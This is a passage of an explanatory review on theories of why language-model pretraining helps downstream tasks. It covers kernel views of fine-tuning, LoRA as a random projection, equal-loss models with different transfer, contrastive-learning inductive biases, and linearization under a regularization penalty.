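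The entailment tasks generally don't fit the theory well. Before fine-tuning, the model was far better than chance on MNLI and on SNLI, a similar task, yet the kernel did poorly on both. On RTE and QNLI, the model began close to chance, and the kernel performed nearly as well as fine-tuning. If only the model's starting performance mattered, the kernel should have come closer to fine-tuning on MNLI and SNLI than on RTE and QNLI. The researchers acknowledge "a deeper mystery" about how fine-tuning works on these tasks.

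They also acknowledge that they studied only classification from few examples, with one masked model and a particular set of prompts. Computing the kernel takes a lot of computation, which makes larger tests difficult. The argument about linearity has continued in later papers. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defends the linear view for fine-tuning with regularization (an added penalty).

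### LoRA as a random projection

The kernel view also offers an explanation of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W at its pretrained value and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. Surprisingly, training so few numbers often works about as well as training all of them.

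In the usual arrangement, as *AILoRA* (2025) describes it, A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so that the correction is zero at first. (The 2023 paper's definition of LoRA has these starting values the other way round, but its formal proof uses the usual arrangement.) Consider one layer, which receives a vector u and computes Wu + BAu. Let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the result of this layer. In full fine-tuning, the layer's contribution to the kernel for two inputs is

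(g · g′)(u · u′)

With LoRA, the gradient with respect to A is zero as long as B is zero, so only B contributes, and it receives Au in place of u. The contribution becomes

(g · g′)(Au · Au′)

The only difference is that a random matrix has compressed u and u′. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a suitably scaled random projection to enough dimensions approximately preserves the inner products among a finite set of vectors, so the two kernels are nearly equal (Theorem 7.2). If full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA training therefore proceeds in nearly the same way.

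The accuracies are consistent with this on some tasks. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, full fine-tuning reached 89.0% and LoRA 89.1%, while the corresponding kernels reached 88.3% and 88.1%. On QNLI, LoRA was five points behind full fine-tuning with 16 examples per class and one point ahead with 64.

However, these experiments used a rank of 8, far below what the theorem requires. For N examples and an error of ε, the rank must be at least 20 log N/ε² if the squared lengths of g and u are at most 1. For 32 examples and an error of 0.5, that is about 277. The argument gives a reason why LoRA can work, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rank at which it worked here. It also doesn't apply to tasks where full fine-tuning doesn't show kernel behaviour.

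The group later used gradients to measure similarity again. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) selected training data by comparing each candidate's gradient with those of a few examples of the target task. Models trained on the 5% of the data selected this way often did better than models trained on all of it. The method needs a short warm-up run first, apparently because the gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow written requests), so they did not assume a fixed kernel.

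## Two disputes: is low pretraining loss enough, and does fine-tuning stay nearly linear?

In the 2020 theorem, lowering the excess loss ε tightens the guarantee for every natural task at once, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. If this explained most of why pretraining helps, engineers could judge a pretrained model by its loss alone, without testing it on any task. They often do, because pretraining loss usually tracks downstream performance well. Critics have therefore looked for models with the same pretraining loss but different downstream performance.

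### Models with the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced such models in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on ordinary text, so they generated artificial text. One source was a probabilistic grammar, which builds each sentence as a tree of symbols by applying rules at random. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the true probability of every masked word and train models until almost no excess loss remained. The downstream tasks were to identify the symbols at particular places in the tree.

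| Masked model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models are transformers with 235 million parameters. The adversarial run added an objective that harms downstream performance but leaves the word predictions intact. This run shows that a model can predict well and transfer badly, though only under an objective that someone would have to add deliberately. The look-up table is a hypothetical network whose features are the true word probabilities. It has the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy of the three.

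More ordinary choices also affected accuracy. Further training kept raising it after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9% on text from the grammar and 2.0% on text written by another language model. On real books, removing two standard forms of regularization from a model with 330 million parameters left its loss at 1.85 but lowered its accuracy after fine-tuning from 84.4% to 83.0% on QNLI and from 90.8% to 89.5% on SST-2. These gaps are small, but replacing the regularization with a method that favours flat minima recovered all of the lost accuracy on QNLI and about half of it on SST-2, despite a slightly worse loss (1.89).

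A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly when the parameters move away from it. Among models with the same loss, the flatter ones tended to do better on downstream tasks. Liu and colleagues also proved that the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, which uses only a few examples at each step, drives a language model towards flatter minima. Flatness may therefore be the inductive bias that the 2020 theory leaves out.

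### How much of this the theorem allows

None of these results contradicts the 2020 theorem, because it gives only an upper bound and a model may do much better than the bound requires. For the grammar, the lowest achievable loss is 3.196, so the standard and adversarial models have excess losses of 0.008 and 0.010. With full coverage and B = 2, the second term of the bound would be 0.25 for the standard model and 0.28 for the adversarial one. This comparison is rough because the theorem is about next-word prediction and these are masked models. A bound this loose allows a gap of seven percentage points but doesn't explain it.

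The look-up table is a harder case for the theory. On Task A, a linear classifier on the true word probabilities reached only 71.2% accuracy. Unless a much better one exists, τ is at least 0.29 for this task. A linear classifier on the transformer's features reached 89.9%. Lower loss can't explain the difference, because the look-up table has no excess loss. The structure of the sentence must have been easier for a linear classifier to use in the transformer's features than in the probabilities. GPT-2's features had a similar but smaller advantage on film reviews.

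Wu, Lee and Ge (2023) reached a related negative theoretical result in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*. They showed that, for models that end in a softmax, low pretraining loss doesn't always guarantee good performance on a downstream task, even if the task depends on the features in a simple way.

A model can have low pretraining loss and still have features that work poorly for a downstream task. Suppose a rare word has a true probability of 0.00001 and the model gives it 0.000001. This adds only about 0.000014 to the excess loss at that position, but it lowers the word's score by 2.3 relative to the other words. A task that depends on that score may go badly wrong. (A classifier on the word probabilities would need a weight of around 100,000 to use such a word, so the 2020 bound would be vacuous here anyway.) Wu and colleagues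 restore the guarantee by making assumptions about the task and assuming that the feature space contains what they call an "anchor vector". They also report experimental evidence that real models have one.

### Arora's own criticism of loss-only theories

Arora co-authored a more general criticism. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examined contrastive learning, a popular method for images. The method makes several altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it, and trains a network to produce similar features for versions of the same image and different features for versions of different images. Arora and others had published a theory of this method in 2019. Like the 2020 theory of language models, it depended on the loss and the data but not on the network.

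In the 2022 paper's main example, each input is a list of numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. The altered versions of an input keep those few unchanged and shrink the rest by a random factor. Ideally, the network would learn to ignore the numbers that shrink. But shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so a sufficiently flexible network can recover the original input exactly and give each input an arbitrary code. These arbitrary codes can have the same contrastive loss as sensible ones.

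Saunshi and colleagues show two sets of features with the same minimal loss, 4.939. A linear classifier is right 100% of the time with one set and 50% with the other, no better than guessing. Lower loss also didn't mean higher accuracy in the networks they trained. A multilayer network had a loss of 5.039 and an accuracy of 74.1%. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, left the loss almost unchanged at 5.040 but raised accuracy to 89.5%. A purely linear network, which is too simple to scramble the inputs, had the highest loss of the three (5.134) but also the highest accuracy (99.5%).

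Later theories again take the network into account. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that a network of limited capacity recovers groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that if the data violate a certain diversity condition, the contrastive loss cannot recover the underlying structure, even with unlimited data, unless the network is suitably constrained.

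The argument applies only partly to language models. A word predictor can't scramble its outputs, because it has to assign probabilities to actual words. But two models with the same loss can differ in their word embeddings and in how they respond to fine-tuning.

### Where natural tasks might come from

The 2020 paper assumes that a task is natural. In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, Wei, Xie and Ma (2021) instead assume that text comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from one word to the next and each state has its own probabilities of producing each word. The class of a text depends on how probable each starting state is, given the text. Under these assumptions, they prove that a linear classifier on the word probabilities will work.

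Suppose the state is either "pleased" or "annoyed". A pleased writer's next word is "good" with probability 0.6, and an annoyed writer's with probability 0.1. If the text makes it 60% likely that the writer is pleased, a perfect predictor gives "good" a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. We can then recover the probability of "pleased" from that prediction, as (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.6. This calculation is linear, so a linear classifier can do it.

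The same method works for any number of states if the states' lists of word probabilities are linearly independent and the chain of states is well behaved. Independence requires at least as many words as states, which the authors consider unrealistic for real language. They show that prompt tuning, which puts a trainable vector in front of the input, needs independence only for the states that matter to the task, under a further technical condition.

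This gives a reason why tasks might be natural, which the 2020 paper lacks. However, it assumes perfect predictions, so it can't show how much a given excess loss hurts downstream performance. It also assumes that text comes from a hidden Markov model, which real text doesn't. And because it treats the pretrained model as a black box, it doesn't help explain differences between models with equal loss. Liu and colleagues found such differences even on text from a hidden Markov model, where larger networks did 4.5% better at nearly the same loss.

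### Loss and success after further training

Malladi co-wrote two 2025 papers on whether a better word predictor is also a better starting point for further training. *The Coverage Principle* is about tasks in which a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. Earlier studies found that success at this strongly predicts how well a model will do after reinforcement learning. The model doesn't need to give a good answer exactly the right probability, as long as it isn't far too low. The paper therefore measures coverage, which is based on how often an answer drawn from the true distribution is at least N times less probable under the model. With N = 100, an answer that people give 10% of the time counts as a miss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1% or less.

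Cross-entropy can be a poor guide to coverage because a few extreme cases can dominate an average. Suppose an outcome that occurs once in a thousand cases never appears in the training data, and the model gives it a probability of zero. The expected loss is then infinite, but the model misses only one case in a thousand. When the researchers trained models on a reasoning task with graphs, the models' distance from the true distribution kept shrinking while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better. The paper's main theorem still shows that next-word prediction tends to produce good coverage, and can do so from less data than a low cross-entropy requires. On this view, next-word prediction still makes later training succeed, but average loss is the wrong measure of progress.

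Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where more pretraining made a model worse after fine-tuning. They compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on an instruction-following dataset, it did about 3% worse on a test of instruction following and 2% worse on a question-answering test. They saw no such decline in models with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

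The versions of OLMo-1B also differed in their final learning rates, so the team trained small models from scratch to remove this difference. The longer a model was pretrained, the more a fixed amount of random noise in its parameters damaged its word predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after longer pretraining. A lower rate reduced the damage, but the model sometimes learned the new task less well. These results don't conflict with the 2020 theorem, which is about a model that stays unchanged. They also don't conflict with the finding that training beyond convergence helps, because pretraining on web text rarely converges, as Springer and colleagues point out.

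To test whether loss is enough, one would train next-word models with different architectures and algorithms on text with known probabilities, stop them at the same excess loss, and measure how much their accuracy varies on many tasks. If it varies little among the kinds of models people build, loss is a sufficient guide in practice. Gaps of around seven points, as on the artificial grammar, would make inductive bias a main part of the explanation. The experiments by Liu and colleagues come closest to this design, but they used masked models instead of next-word models.

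### Adam and the kernel formula

The strongest version of the 2023 account is that the pretrained model's gradients already determine the outcome of fine-tuning when the prompt is suitable, as they largely did on film reviews. One objection concerns the Adam optimizer.

Yang and Littwin (2023) identify the problem with large batches in *Tensor Programs IVb*. Very wide networks trained with Adam have a regime in which the gradients stay fixed, as in ordinary kernel behaviour, but the change in output is a nonlinear function of the error signals rather than a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

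This is because Adam, like SignGD, processes the gradient of a whole batch at once. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its gradient is (1, 0.5) on one favourable review and (−0.4, 1) on another, with equal error signals. The combined gradient is (0.6, 1.5), so SignGD raises both parameters by the same amount. If it took the reviews one at a time, the signs would be (1, 1) and then (−1, 1). The first parameter would rise and then fall back, and only the second would change overall. The effect of a batch is therefore not the sum of the effects of its reviews. The sign-based formula in the 2023 paper is for steps on a single example, where this problem doesn't arise.

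This objection counts against using kernel regression to predict the result of training with Adam, but not against the idea of a small, nearly linear change, since the gradients stay fixed. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) recovers a tangent kernel for a slightly modified Adam, which replaces the running average of squared gradients with its expected value.

The learning rate may be a bigger problem. Yang and Littwin note that, under the standard scaling, a wide network shows kernel behaviour when trained by plain gradient descent at the largest stable learning rate, but learns new features when trained with Adam at its largest stable rate. Their result is about training from random parameters, so it doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning. But the rate that gives the best accuracy in fine-tuning may also be too large for the 2023 theorem to apply.

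### Keeping the model close to where it started

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* instead forces the change to be small by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ denotes the pretrained parameters and θ the current ones. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The paper proves a limit on how far the fine-tuned model's outputs can drift from those of a linear model trained on the same data, but this limit grows with training time even when the penalty is strong.

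The main experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA at rank 8. These are some of the results on SST-2:

| Penalty λ | Distance from pretrained parameters | Gap to linear model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty keeps the parameters close, but its effect on linearity is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At λ = 10, the distance fell by 87% but the gap by only 17%, and small penalties widened the gap. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of 10 cut the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. A penalty of 50 cut it only slightly further and lowered accuracy by five points.

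At λ = 10, the two models' predictions on SST-2 still differed noticeably, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.43. If that is an average per example, it is about the divergence between giving the same answer a 95% probability and a 54% probability. Two such models would still choose the same class, which may be why a linear approximation can match the accuracy of fine-tuning without matching its predicted probabilities.

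Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and the theory doesn't cover it. The authors suspect that a similar restraint sometimes arises without one, but leave the question open. A closely related abstract, *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization*, states that a linear approximation does not always describe fine-tuning well. The measurements on SST-2 are ambiguous because the run without a penalty was closer to its linear model than the runs with weak penalties were.

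The kernel may be useful even where it is inexact. Before training, the researchers computed the kernel and its condition number (roughly, the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue) on 32 random examples from each of four datasets. When they fine-tuned only the first and last layers, the datasets with lower condition numbers also had lower loss on new examples. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the comparison shows which datasets are easier without testing whether training is linear. But the calculation is quick, taking about four minutes on a large set of Yelp reviews, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning.

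The growing fragility that Springer and colleagues observed doesn't settle the matter either, because larger gradients would make the same parameter change do more damage even if the model's output were exactly linear in its parameters. A direct test would repeat the 2023 paper's checks of linearization and fixed features on ordinary fine-tuning, at the learning rate engineers would choose. It would compare the model's outputs on new inputs with those the pretrained gradients predict, because accuracy alone is too coarse. The experiments in both papers on linearity used models of only about 125 million parameters, so the same measurements on much larger next-word models, and on tasks where the model writes text, would show how far the kernel account extends.
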